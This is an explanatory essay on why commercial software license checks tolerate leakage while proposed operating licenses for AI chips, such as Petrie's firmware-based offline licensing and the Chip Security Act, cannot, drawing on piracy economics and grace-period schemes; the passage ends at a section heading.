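# Why commercial license enforcement tolerates leakage that AI chip governance cannot

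## How license checks work in commercial products and in proposals for AI chips

A license check is the step in which a product checks for a valid license before it works, or works fully. Software companies have built these checks into their products for decades, and some hardware makers do the same. The checks still allow a good deal of leakage, which is use that a license is meant to prevent. Some customers install a program on more machines than they paid for, some keep using it after their license expires, and some never had a license. Most vendors tolerate some leakage.

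In recent years researchers and a few lawmakers have proposed a similar check for AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Under these proposals a chip would compute only while it held an operating license, a renewable permission that a regulator issues for that particular chip. An export license, by contrast, is a government's permission to ship the chip to a buyer abroad, and it does not control the chip after the sale. If a smuggler then moves the chip to an unauthorized person or country, which is known as diversion, the chip still works as well as before. Operating licenses are meant to prevent diverted chips from continuing to work.

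### A commercial check from start to finish

Suppose an engineering firm buys fifty licenses for a design program. The vendor sends a license file, a short text that lists the product, the number of people who may use it at once, the expiry date and the computer that will store the file. The file also includes a digital signature, a string of characters that the vendor computes from the file's contents with a secret key. The program uses a matching public key to check that the signature fits the contents, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. If someone at the firm changes "50" to "500", the signature no longer fits and the program rejects the file.

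The firm puts the file on a license server, a small program on its own network. When an engineer opens the design program, it sends the server a request. The server checks that the license is in date and that a place is free, then marks one place as taken and returns an approval. The design program then runs, repeating the request periodically so that the server can free the place if the engineer's computer crashes. The fifty-first engineer gets a message that no license is available. Products for single users often skip the server and read a signed file on the user's own disk, while many subscription products send their request to a server that the vendor runs.

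A lapsed license seldom stops a product at once. The program typically shows warnings for some weeks before the expiry date, and after that date it may keep running for a grace period. It may then lose some functions, so that engineers can open their drawings but not save changes, before it finally no longer starts. The grace period also applies when the program cannot reach its license server, so that a server crash does not cause a false lockout, in which the check stops a legitimate user. Some contracts replace most of the technical check with self-reporting, in which the customer counts and declares its own use and the vendor keeps a right to audit.

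These license checks run on machines the customer controls. A determined customer can patch the program to skip the check, or set the computer's clock back to keep the license from expiring. The vendor's remedy is then a contract claim, an audit or a lawsuit.

### Petrie's license file and what the chip does with it

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how to put the license check inside the chip. Other researchers had already outlined this approach, called offline licensing, in which the chip checks a signed license file itself and needs no internet connection. Petrie wanted the simplest version that chip makers could deliver within a year, ideally to chips already sold, and so proposed a firmware update. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware, and a manufacturer can usually replace it after the sale.

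The license is a small file containing one chip's identity number, the license's own number, and a quantity of clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. That quantity is the compute allowance, the fixed amount of work the chip may do before it needs another operating license. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles per second would use up in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. A regulator signs the file with its secret key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

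Petrie considered finer measures of use but chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and because they track time in use more closely than any other measure, which makes it easy to write rules around them. A cycle count doesn't show what the chip is computing, but this design doesn't need that information because it only switches chips on or off.

The chip then goes through the following steps.

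1. At power-up the chip verifies that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then searches its memory for a license it has not used. The owner can store several in advance, so that work need not stop each time one runs out.
2. It puts the license through four tests. The identity number in the file must match the chip's own. The license number must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible quantity (a negative one fails, for example). And the signature must fit both the file's contents and the regulator's public key.
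3. If no license passes, the chip returns an error message that asks for one, and does no computation until it has one.
4. If a license passes, the chip records the license number in secure memory, which marks the file as spent, and adds the allowance to a meter. From then on the owner can use the chip normally.
5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to looking for a license.

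The identity number prevents an owner from running thousands of chips on one license file. The rising license number prevents the owner from reusing a file on the same chip forever, and the signature prevents the owner from writing a new one. The rising number works only if the owner cannot rewrite the memory that records it. Petrie therefore suggests storing the record in eFuses, microscopic links that the chip can burn once and nobody can restore. For chips without such memory, he describes a fallback in which the chip generates a new request containing random data every time it starts. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, and the signed reply works only for that request.

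The chip license check has parts similar to the engineering firm's, but Petrie's steps include no warning phase or grace period, so the chip stops when the meter reaches zero. In the basic version, the owner also loses any remaining allowance when the power goes off. The chip license is looser than a commercial one in one respect, because the file carries no expiry date. Setting back a clock therefore gains the owner nothing, but unused licenses stay valid and an owner could stockpile them.

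The scheme must also withstand attempts to get around the firmware. Modified firmware fails the signature test at power-up. An owner might instead install an older, genuine version from before the licensing update, so the chip must store a minimum version number that can only go up. A regulator would use attestation to check whether owners have installed the update. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or use, which others can verify. Each chip signs with its own secret key, and the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. The same statement could show that an owner has used earlier licenses instead of saving them up.

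None of this stops a physical attack by someone with a soldering iron or a laboratory. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only version is open to such attacks, and relies on their being expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Tamper-evident construction would help. Like the seal on an electricity meter, it makes physical interference visible afterwards without necessarily preventing it, so it is useful only if someone inspects the chip.

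Petrie guessed in 2024 that a chip maker could build a proof of concept of this design in three months and a sturdier version in six. Based on a short passage in a product brief, he thought that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, probably had the essential security features, but he could not tell how much secure memory it had to spare for recording used licenses. He was an outsider working from limited public documentation, and the design existed only on paper.

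### What the license is for, and the commercial precedent

The main purpose of licensing AI chips is to make smuggled and stolen chips useless. A thief could use stolen chips only until their remaining allowance, if any, ran out. A smuggler would have to keep deceiving the regulator by giving a false location for the chips in each license application. If an inspector found chips missing from a data center, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for them, wherever they were.

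Petrie also suggests that regulators could withhold licenses from many owners at once if researchers found very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system. The chips would stop when their allowances ran out, without a shutdown command, so the speed of the halt would depend on how much allowance owners had left. The mechanism could appeal to chip makers because a government that trusted it might let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. Petrie thinks the makers should not decide who gets a license, partly because refusing their own customers would be bad publicity.

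Advocates of chip licenses point to ordinary licensing as a precedent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likens the renewable key in a chip to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and adds that hardware operating licenses of this kind are already used in some commercial contexts. It also lists related mechanisms already in use. Apple uses them on the iPhone's chip to block unauthorized applications, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

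CNAS warned that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and that they would need hardening before anyone relied on them for export controls. It estimated that this work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Commercial practice is good evidence that a manufacturer can make a chip stop working when its key expires. It is much weaker evidence that the chip will stay disabled when its owner has the money and motive to restart it, because few commercial products have ever had to withstand such an attempt.

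### The law in December 2026

In the United States the operating license is still a proposal, and the rules in force cover sales and access. Since October 2022 companies have typically needed an export license to sell advanced chips to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a further rule against using such chips remotely through data centers in other countries, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Neither rule affects how the chips work. The smuggling of chips past the export rules is no longer in dispute. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, told a Senate committee on December 3 that smugglers were taking them into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026).

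The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to passage, would have required makers, as introduced in May 2025, to build in technology to verify where their chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Later drafts have left the method fairly open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: facility inspections, company declarations, and a signal that the chip sends when it comes online. Makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion. But the Act would give officials no means of switching off a chip found in the wrong country, as the Argentine news site Infobae noted in November.

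By then the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defense bill. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to keep it in the final text, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. That made passage likely, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but in early December it had not yet voted on this one. Before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its own tracking software, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

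Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, is the only declared advocate of operating licenses in the House. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he wanted rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, includes the tracking. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which a chip would have to verify a license to operate before it could connect. Foster also said that Nvidia's engineers and other representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, although an industry group to which Nvidia belongs had called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He had nothing in writing from Nvidia, and its representatives were discussing only tracking, which requires much less of a chip than a license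 does.

### Five premises

A regulator who adopted Foster's idea would have to decide how strict the license check should be. The argument against making it as lenient as commercial checks, which would seem the natural model, has five premises.

1. An unlicensed copy costs a seller little. The vendor of the design program loses at most a fee, and often not even that, since some of the people running free copies would never have paid.
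2. Forgiving checks suit customers who are mostly honest and within reach of the law. The engineering firm has an address, a contract and a reputation.
3. A chip license faces buyers who will pay to defeat it, and whom the law may not reach.
4. One break can free many chips. The danger is a scalable break, a way of defeating the check that, once found, costs little to repeat on each further chip.
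5. Nobody can recover the resulting harm afterwards. A vendor can send a bill for last year's unlicensed use, whereas a regulator cannot take back a model that somebody has trained on smuggled chips.

If all five conditions hold, a regulator cannot tolerate the leakage that a software vendor accepts. This conclusion depends heavily on the fourth condition. If attackers had to spend weeks of skilled work on each chip, a regulator could lose some chips and still keep any one buyer from assembling enough to matter.

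## Why a seller can profit from unlicensed copies

The argument against lenient chip licenses starts from the premise that an unlicensed copy costs a seller little. Since the early 1990s, economists have described conditions under which a software seller gains more from a copier than it loses. Unlicensed copying, which they usually call piracy, costs the seller nothing if the copier would never have bought the program. It can also raise the price that paying customers accept, because many programs are worth more when more people use them, and it can turn copiers into customers years later. A seller may benefit in one of these ways and not in the others.

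### Copiers who would never have bought

In 2006 Microsoft estimated that piracy had cost it about $14 billion the previous year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Piracy Opens Doors for Windows* (2006). Windows and Office then sold for as much as $669, close to a year's average household income in some developing countries. Few of those households would have paid that price even if Microsoft had stopped all unlicensed copying, and an accurate estimate of its losses would leave out the people who would not have paid.

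Published piracy rates have a similar problem. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that Microsoft backs, estimated the 2004 rate at 21% in the United States and more than 90% in Vietnam. *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* lists gaps in the method behind such figures. For example, the group's earlier consultants took the amount of software on a typical computer from American market research and did not explain whether they adjusted it for other countries. If they made no adjustment, they overstated piracy wherever people install fewer programs than Americans do.

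A copier who would never have bought the product doesn't change the seller's profit. Belleflamme and Peitz (2010), in *Digital Piracy*, a survey of the theory, begin with the basic case of a single seller whose product doesn't become more valuable as more people use it. The illegal copy competes with the original, usually as a cheaper and somewhat worse version. If the copy is bad enough, or hard enough to get, nobody wants it and the seller keeps charging the full monopoly price. Otherwise the seller earns less than before, whether it cuts its price until everyone prefers the original or keeps the price higher and lets some people copy.

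Sellers of recorded music seem to have done worse. The Los Angeles Times reported that people generally pirated songs instead of buying CDs, and that music revenue was falling in most countries. Little-known artists were a partial exception, because copies could win them listeners whom radio did not reach.

### When extra users raise the price

Tolerating unlicensed copies can increase a seller's profit when the product has a network effect, meaning each user gets more out of it as more people use it. People who use the same spreadsheet program can exchange files, and a popular program has more books written about it.

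Suppose 100 firms each value a program at $100 plus $0.50 for every user, and 100 students would pay at most $20 each. If the seller can prevent all copying and sells only to the firms, the program has 100 users, so each firm values it at $150. The seller charges $150 and earns $15,000. If it instead charged $20 and sold to everyone, it would earn only $4,000.

If the students copy the program freely, it has 200 users, so each firm values it at $200. The seller then earns $20,000 from the same 100 customers, a third more than without the copying, even though the students pay nothing.

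| Policy | Price to firms | Students | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect protection, one low price for all | $20 | buy at $20 | $4,000 |
| Perfect protection, firms only | $150 | go without | $15,000 |
| Students copy | $200 | copy | $20,000 |
| Students and 25 of the firms copy | $200 | copy | $15,000 |
| Perfect protection, separate student edition | $200 | buy at $20 | $22,000 |

The gain disappears if too many firms copy. Firms that copy still count as users, so the others still value the program at $200, but each one that stops paying costs the seller $200. When 25 of the 100 firms copy, revenue falls to $15,000, the same as with perfect protection, and any further copying leaves the seller worse off. This threshold depends on the strength of the network effect. If each user added only $0.10, the seller would earn $11,000 with protection and $12,000 with student copying, and protection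 would earn more once a little over 8% of the firms copied. Without any network effect, protection would earn more as soon as one firm copied.

*Software Piracy* (Conner and Rumelt, 1991) works out the general case for a single seller. Stronger protection raised both price and profit when there was no network effect, but profit could rise or fall when there was one. AcaWiki's *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy* gives their condition for leaving a program unprotected: the network effect is strong, and protection mainly drives copiers out of the user base instead of turning them into buyers. The students in the example fully meet this condition, since none of them would buy at $150. Conner and Rumelt also found cases in which the seller's best price was lower without protection, so paying customers gained too. In the example, the firms gain nothing because the seller charges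 them the full value of the extra users.

The example assumes that most firms will pay $200 for something the students get free. Firms need a reason to pay, such as technical support that comes only with a license, or the risk of a lawsuit. If each firm values the support and the avoided legal risk at $170 in total, it will pay no more than that, and the seller earns $17,000 by tolerating the students' copies. If each firm values them at less than $150, the seller earns less than it would with perfect protection.

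*Impact of Network Externality on End-User Piracy* (Poddar and Lu, 2017) models a market in which every consumer is a potential copier. A copy is a poorer product than the original and gives its user only part of the benefit of the network. The seller can spend money to make copying more costly, and the law adds a further cost. In this model, one more copier adds as much to the value of a copy as to the value of the original, so the seller cannot charge more for the original. One more buyer adds more value to the original than to the copy, because buyers benefit more from each other than copiers benefit from them. A stronger network effect therefore gives the seller more reason to turn copiers into buyers, and Poddar and Lu found that the seller then spends more on deterrence and the piracy rate falls. Tolerating piracy is profitable only where the law gives little protection and consumers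 differ widely in how much they value the program, relative to the strength of the network effect.

This result seems to contradict Conner and Rumelt's, but much of the difference comes from who is able to copy. A network effect gives the seller a reason to tolerate copying when copiers and paying customers are separate groups, as students and firms largely are. If the same people choose between copying and paying, the seller has reason to be strict, because each copier who adds to the network also makes copying more attractive to the next customer.

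Even with separate groups, allowing piracy may no longer be profitable if the seller can charge potential copiers a different price from everyone else, according to an argument by King and Lampe (2003) that Poddar and Lu cite. In the example, a protected student edition at $20 keeps all 200 users and brings in $22,000. This works only if firms cannot buy the student edition and a student costs less than $20 to supply and support. The experts whom the Los Angeles Times consulted thought that Microsoft would lose money on every copy of Windows it sold for, say, $10, after paying for manufacturing, distribution and support. Pirates distributed Windows at no cost to Microsoft, and their copies did not undercut its normal prices.

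### Two sellers competing for the same users

A seller with competitors has another motive. *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection* (Shy and Thisse, 1999) models two sellers whose programs cannot read each other's files. Consumers' tastes range evenly from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other. Half the consumers place a high value on the support that comes with a purchase, while the other half have no use for it and will copy if they can. Each seller decides whether to protect its program from copying, and then both set prices. Protection is assumed to cost nothing and work perfectly.

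The outcome depends on a number that Shy and Thisse call μ, which measures how much each consumer gains from other users of the same program and can be at most 0.5. When μ is below about 0.28, both sellers protect their programs. From there up to 0.4, only one does. The unprotected seller has fewer paying customers than its rival but earns more, because its copiers make the program more valuable and let it charge a higher price. Shy and Thisse set aside the range between 0.4 and 0.44. Above about 0.44, either both sellers protect or neither does, and both earn more when neither does. Shy and Thisse expect sellers to settle on that outcome.

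Competition on price explains the change. When the network effect is strong, protected sellers cut their prices to win the second half of the market as well, because each extra user makes a program more attractive to the first half. If the programs are unprotected, people in the second half copy whichever they prefer, and neither seller needs a discount to attract them. At a μ of 0.45, the formulas give a price of 0.18 without protection and 0.07 with it, in units where 1 is the cost to a consumer of using a program at the far end of the line. Each seller's profit is 0.091 without protection and 0.056 with it. At a μ of 0.2, protection is more profitable, and each seller earns 0.40 if both protect and 0.375 if neither does.

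But if the market contained only the consumers who want support, each seller would earn 0.275 at a μ of 0.45, about three times what it earns by tolerating copies. In this model, sellers tolerate copying only because it is the least costly way to deal with consumers who will not pay much.

Shy and Thisse offered their model as one explanation of why software companies had dropped copy protection since the mid-1980s. MicroPro announced in February 1985 that it would remove protection from its word processor WordStar 2000, and Ashton-Tate did the same for its database program dBase in August 1986. These decisions are weak evidence for the network explanation, however, because protection also annoyed paying customers, as Shy and Thisse acknowledge. According to the Los Angeles Times, customers complained that it caused bugs and prevented them from reinstalling programs after a breakdown, while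 hackers soon got around each new method. A company with no network effect might have dropped protection for those reasons alone.

### Copiers who pay later

The models so far compare a seller's position with and without copying at one moment. A seller with a new product must also attract its first users, who have little reason to join a network with no one else on it.

*The Effect of Piracy on the Market Penetration of Subscription Software* (Haruvy, Mahajan and Prasad, 2004) studies how copying could solve this problem for programs that customers must keep paying for. A renewable chip license resembles a software subscription more than a one-time purchase. One example in the paper is the statistical program SAS, whose users had to obtain a new key every year. In each period of the model, a consumer buys the software, copies it or goes without. The seller decides how well copies work and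 can disable the program's own functions, the functions that connect users to each other, such as file sharing, or both.

Suppose a program on its own is worth $10 a month to everyone, connections to all the other consumers are worth another $20, and the best alternative is worth $4. The seller must choose one price for the life of the product. If the seller prevents all copying, the first customers find an empty network and will join only if the program costs $6 or less. Suppose instead that the seller allows copies with half the functions and half the connections. At launch a copy is worth $5, so people copy rather than use the alternative. Copiers add a little less to the network than buyers do, so suppose connections are worth $16 to a buyer once everyone is copying. A licensed program is then worth $26 and a copy $13, so the seller can charge almost $13, more than twice the price it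 could charge without copying, and everybody buys.

Haruvy and colleagues proved that, if all consumers are alike and the program on its own is worth at least as much as the alternative, allowing piracy is always more profitable than preventing it. They also proved that a seller who allows piracy should protect its product more heavily than one who prevents it, because the copies have to be good enough to attract new users but bad enough that those users later buy the program. In the end nobody copies, so the leakage in this model is temporary, and the seller accepts it to launch the product.

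The assumption that everyone is alike is a strong one. Haruvy and colleagues recommend against tolerating piracy when protection is costly, the network effect is weak, the product spreads quickly or has a short life, or the seller discounts future profit heavily. They also mention other ways to build a network, such as a low introductory price, free copies for influential users, or a free version with fewer functions. They consider piracy a reasonable alternative if the seller wants something cheaper than making its product compatible with existing ones, or knows too little about the market to choose who should get free copies.

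Kunin (2004), in *Why do Software Manufacturers Tolerate Piracy in Transition and Less Developed Countries?*, explains why a vendor might tolerate almost universal copying in a country, and even translate its product for the copiers. In his model, copyright enforcement is weak in the first period and stronger in the second. If the product has a network effect and the vendor expects enforcement to improve, it profits overall by entering early, even at an initial loss, because the country is already using its product by the second period. The expected improvement matters because the vendor needs some way to recover later what it gives up early on.

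Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had described almost the same plan for China six years earlier. In May 1998 he and the investor Warren Buffett took questions from business students at the University of Washington, in a conversation printed in Fortune as *The Bill & Warren Show* (1998). Gates said that about three million computers were sold in China each year and that people there did not pay for the software, though someday they would. "As long as they're going to steal it, we want them to steal ours," he said. He expected the users to become "sort of addicted" and Microsoft to find a way to collect payment within the next decade. China then accounted for well under 1% of Microsoft's sales.

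Microsoft came to tolerate piracy in China out of necessity, and the approach worked only slowly. *How Microsoft conquered China* (Kirkpatrick, 2007) recounts that the company at first charged the same prices there as elsewhere and sued businesses that used its software illegally, but regularly lost in court. Beijing's city government began installing Linux, a free operating system, on its workers' computers. By 2001 Microsoft's executives were concluding that their usual prices could not work where the law was so weak. In 2007 Gates conceded that tolerating piracy had been the best long-term strategy. By then Windows ran on an estimated 90% of China's 120 million PCs, partly because a pirated copy cost no more than Linux, and Microsoft was selling Chinese students a package of Windows and Office for $3.

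Fortune estimated Microsoft's 2007 revenue in China at more than $700 million, about 1.5% of its worldwide sales. That is roughly $6.50 for each PC that ran Windows. Enforcement did improve, as Kunin's model requires. In 2006 the Chinese government ordered manufacturers to install a licensed operating system on every PC before it left the factory, and by the end of 2007 piracy had declined and the Windows division's results had improved, according to Internet News' *Microsoft's Piracy Fight Gains Momentum in China* (2007). Yet many copiers never became customers. Fortune (2018) reported that after Steve Ballmer left as chief executive, Microsoft offered Chinese users a free upgrade to Windows 10 even if they were running a bootleg version.

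Microsoft's experience in China shows that a seller can lose nearly every sale in a country for a decade and still profit in the end, but not that the lost sales caused the profit. China is one market, Microsoft is an unusually strong company, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had been able to enforce its licenses from the start.

### Evidence and limits

Direct evidence that copying increases software sales is hard to get, because researchers have to estimate what buyers would have done without copies. Givon and colleagues (1995), whose result Shy and Thisse report, studied British sales of word processors and spreadsheets and attributed roughly 80% of them to pirates' influence. Their diffusion model describes how a product spreads through a whole market as existing users influence new ones. Sales would have fallen by 80% without the pirates only if nobody else had persuaded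 the same buyers, which is unlikely for products as widely used as word processors.

The network effect in the example with firms and students cannot keep adding $0.50 per user forever, because a firm exchanges files with only so many people. If users beyond the hundredth add nothing, the firms alone provide the whole benefit. Revenue is then $15,000 whether or not the students copy, and it falls if even one firm copies. A vendor with a large paying market is closer to this situation than a newcomer is, so tolerance that made sense at launch can become a mistake later.

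Sellers can also tolerate copying to different degrees. Lahiri (2012) studied whether a seller should give users of illegal copies security patches, updates that change how the program works, both or neither. Lahiri showed that providing neither can be the best policy even when the network effect is strong, contrary to the conventional view that a stronger network effect justifies more generosity. Haruvy and colleagues also found that a seller that doesn't try to stop copying may still have good reason to make the copies worse.

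### The same sums for a regulator

When a seller profits from unlicensed copies, it is because an extra user, licensed or not, adds something the seller can charge for. A regulator that issues operating licenses for AI chips gains nothing this way. Its purpose is to keep certain people from computing with the chips, so an extra unauthorized user is the harm the license is meant to prevent.

A software vendor loses nothing when the copier would never have bought the product, but a regulator's licensing scheme exists to stop the users who could never have obtained a license. The network effect may still operate, since programmers who learn to use a smuggled chip become more familiar with its maker's tools, but any gain from that goes to the maker. A maker could therefore profit from leakage that its government wants to end, which gives the regulator a reason not to let the maker alone decide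 how strict the check is.

Kunin's vendor can wait for enforcement to improve because the users it tolerated still need the product and can start paying for it, but a regulator cannot undo the work that unauthorized chips have already done. Losses from piracy are also often partly transfers. *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* notes that if piracy reduces sales without reducing the incentive to create, it can be regarded as moving wealth from creators to consumers, with no net loss to society. An unauthorized user's benefit from a smuggled chip does not offset the regulator's loss in this way, because the regulator was trying to prevent that benefit.

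A government might want foreign companies to depend on its own country's chips instead of building up a rival supplier, just as Gates preferred pirated Windows to Linux. That may justify selling more chips and licensing more buyers, but it does little to justify ignoring chips that run without a license, since a government that wanted a particular buyer to use them could license that buyer.

In the example, the students' copies earned the seller an extra $5,000, so a quarter of its paying customers could copy before perfect protection would have been more profitable. A regulator gains nothing from leakage to offset the harm, so it can tolerate only an amount small enough to do little damage. The damage depends mostly on how much computing power any one buyer can collect.

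## Why commercial schemes choose grace periods and self-reporting

Every license check lets some unlicensed users in (leakage) and locks some paying customers out (false lockout), and reducing one error tends to increase the other. A seller therefore has a reason to tolerate some unlicensed copies even if it gains nothing from them.

When a program can't reach its license server, it often can't determine whether the server has crashed or the customer has disconnected the computer to keep using software they no longer pay for. Shutting down immediately would lock out paying customers, but continuing to run indefinitely would give free use to those who have stopped paying. A grace period keeps the program running for a limited time, then shuts it down if it still can't reach the server. This works because most crashed servers come back within days, while a customer who has stopped paying stays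 disconnected.

### What a false lockout costs the seller

A false lockout usually costs the seller more than leakage does, because it happens to a paying customer. If the engineering firm's license server fails on the morning before a deadline, the design program won't open, and the vendor's support staff spend hours finding the fault. The firm may ask for a refund or compensation for the lost work. It also has a reason to consider a competitor at renewal, and its engineers will tell colleagues at other firms what happened. The vendor can lose years of fees, whereas a strict check brings in little from dishonest customers, some of whom will patch the program rather than pay.

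Losing access to software can harm a customer by much more than the software's price, and at least one vendor's grace periods closely match that harm. According to *Network connectivity failure*, a help page from the factory software vendor Rockwell Automation, a product keeps working for seven days after its activation fails and displays a warning every four hours. Every Rockwell product that affects a running system has a grace period. Design products, whose failure would not halt a running system, may have none.

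### How long the grace period should be

A seller should choose the grace period that minimizes the expected cost of lockouts plus the fees it loses to customers who exploit the delay. For a grace period of *g* days, the yearly cost is:

(outages longer than *g* days × cost of one lockout) + (dishonest customers × daily fee × *g*)

Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a seller has 1,000 customers who each pay $10 a day. Five customers a year have an outage longer than seven days, and each resulting lockout costs the seller $50,000. Ten dishonest customers use the full grace period once a year without paying. With a seven-day grace period, the seller loses $250,000 to lockouts and $700 in unpaid fees. With a 90-day grace period, which outlasts nearly every outage, the seller avoids almost all of the $250,000 and loses $9,000 in unpaid fees.

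A lockout cost of $50,000 is high for a customer who pays $3,650 a year, but the 90-day period is cheaper as long as a lockout costs more than $1,660, which is less than six months' fees. Losing even one year's renewal from each locked-out customer would cost the seller more than that. At $50,000 per lockout, about 300 of the 1,000 customers, rather than ten, would have to exploit the longer period before the seven-day one became cheaper. If the original ten never paid at all, the seller would lose $36,500 a year, still less than the cost of one lockout.

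The best grace period depends on how quickly long outages become rare. If the number of outages that outlast it halves with each extra week, the total cost is lowest at nine weeks, about $7,300 a year. It is about $250,700 at seven days, $28,600 at 30 days and $9,100 at 90 days. A period about a month too short adds more than $21,000 a year, compared with less than $2,000 for one about a month too long, so a seller unsure of its figures should lean toward a longer period.

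This calculation's main weakness is that it holds the number of dishonest customers fixed. More customers may learn to exploit a generous grace period, especially if they can restart it. The seller needs something besides the check to keep that number low.

### Four schemes in current use

Vendors' grace periods range from minutes to months. Much of the variation comes from the type of interruption that each one covers.

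Microsoft's volume activation scheme for large customers has one of the longest grace periods. The customer runs its own activation server, and each Windows computer must contact it at least once every 180 days, according to Microsoft's *Guidelines for troubleshooting the Key Management Service (KMS)*. Computers try every seven days, so activation lapses only after about 25 failed attempts in a row. The server activates desktop versions of Windows only after at least 25 computers have contacted it, so the scheme is awkward for anyone except an organization. An older Microsoft reference lists 30 more days of grace after the 180, followed by a "notification mode". Oakland University's *Microsoft Windows and Office Activation*, a support page for staff and students, describes this mode as reduced functionality.

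Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one physical chip, is much stricter and closer to chip licensing. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* explains that a machine starts at full capability even without a license. After 20 minutes without one, the software caps the display at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its chips. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. The restrictions end when the machine obtains a license, as Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* confirms. Nvidia has therefore already sold a product that withdraws computing power from unlicensed users. But the timer starts when the machine does, so restarting the machine would seem to give the user another 20 minutes at full speed.

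The animation program Maya also uses a floating license, like the engineering firm's design program. According to Autodesk's *Losing connection to the license server*, Maya has 120 minutes to reconnect, and the user then has another ten to save any work. A much longer period would be easy to abuse, because a studio could start Maya on one computer, disconnect it, and start Maya on another once the server freed the license. Unity, which makes game development software, allows 30 extra days on its floating licenses, but these cover late renewal of the whole server's license. Renewals need more time because a purchase can wait weeks for approval, while an administrator can often restart a crashed server in an hour.

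The fourth scheme, from the network-equipment maker Cisco, has no cutoff for most licenses. Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy* describes the scheme's aim as licensing that does not interrupt the customer's network.

| Scheme | Time allowed without a valid check | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft volume activation | 180 days since last contact, with a warning from day 150 | Activation lapses, followed by notices |
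| Nvidia virtual GPU | 20 minutes at full capability | Slower at first, and CUDA stops at 24 hours |
| Autodesk Maya, floating license | 120 minutes, plus 10 to save work | The program exits |
| Cisco, ordinary subscription license | 90 days to report use | The device keeps working, and Cisco bills for unpaid use |

### Reporting now and paying later

Cisco's scheme is a form of self-reporting, although the device does the counting. A router or switch records which licensed features it uses and when, and keeps the record in encrypted storage. It can sign the record with a key tied to that device, so that any tampering can be detected. The customer sends the report to Cisco over the internet, or uploads it as a file if the device is on an isolated network. Cisco compares the report with what the customer bought and charges for any difference.

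Cisco lets customers turn on a more expensive set of features than they paid for, as long as they report the change within 90 days. Cisco's *Smart Licensing Using Policy Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes the reporting policy as "a soft requirement on the device, not enforced". Reports are signed, which prevents customers from changing them but does not force customers to send them. Cisco can also relax the reporting terms for customers it trusts. Most leakage under this arrangement is late payment.

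Cisco enforces licenses more strictly where it can do so without stopping a network. In the cloud version of its network-management product, advanced features stop when a license expires, but basic ones continue. In the version that customers run on their own servers, Cisco only records the use and bills for it.

Nvidia relies entirely on the contract to enforce part of its virtual GPU licensing. In some of these deployments, the software never requests a license, and its status command lists the product as licensed even when nobody has bought one. Some deployments for shared applications require a license for every simultaneous user, but the software checks for only one. A company with 200 such users owes Nvidia for 200 licenses but could pass the check with one.

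### Audits and back-payment

A vendor that lets unpaid use continue relies on its contract to collect the money later. The contract typically lets the vendor audit the customer's records and charge for undeclared use, and the vendor can sue if the customer refuses. It can also withhold updates and technical support, which matters most to customers who depend on the product. Copying the software without permission doesn't give a customer access to the engineers who fix it.

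Audits seem to be common among organizations that employ people to manage their software licenses. Flexera, which sells license-management tools, surveyed 512 such people for its *State of ITAM Report* (2026). In the past year, 48% of their organizations had been audited or notified of an audit. Of that group, 64% named Microsoft, which amounts to about 31% of all the organizations. Over three years, 44% of the organizations had spent more than $1 million on vendors' audits.

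Flexera has a commercial interest in making audits look frequent and expensive. The $1 million is also an estimate of what customers spent, which may include staff time and advisers, not of what vendors recovered. CFO Dive, a business news site, reported that in an earlier Flexera survey the number of organizations owing $10 million or more after an audit had nearly doubled in a year. That is closer to a measure of recovery, but a near doubling means little if the starting number was small.

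Even frequent audits deter cheating only if customers who are caught pay more than they would have paid by being honest. Suppose a vendor audits a random 31% of its customers each year and every audit finds all undeclared use. Each customer then has about a two-thirds chance of being audited at least once in three years. If a customer hides $100,000 of use and the vendor charges only the normal price when it finds out, the customer at worst pays what it already owed. If the vendor adds a 50% surcharge, the customer has a two-thirds chance of losing $50,000 and a one-third chance of saving $100,000, so hiding the use and declaring it cost the same on average. With any higher surcharge, declaring it is cheaper on average.

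Real vendors don't audit at random, and a customer may hide its copies well. But a vendor can tolerate a missed check fairly easily if it knows who the customer is and can make the customer pay.

### Customers a court can reach

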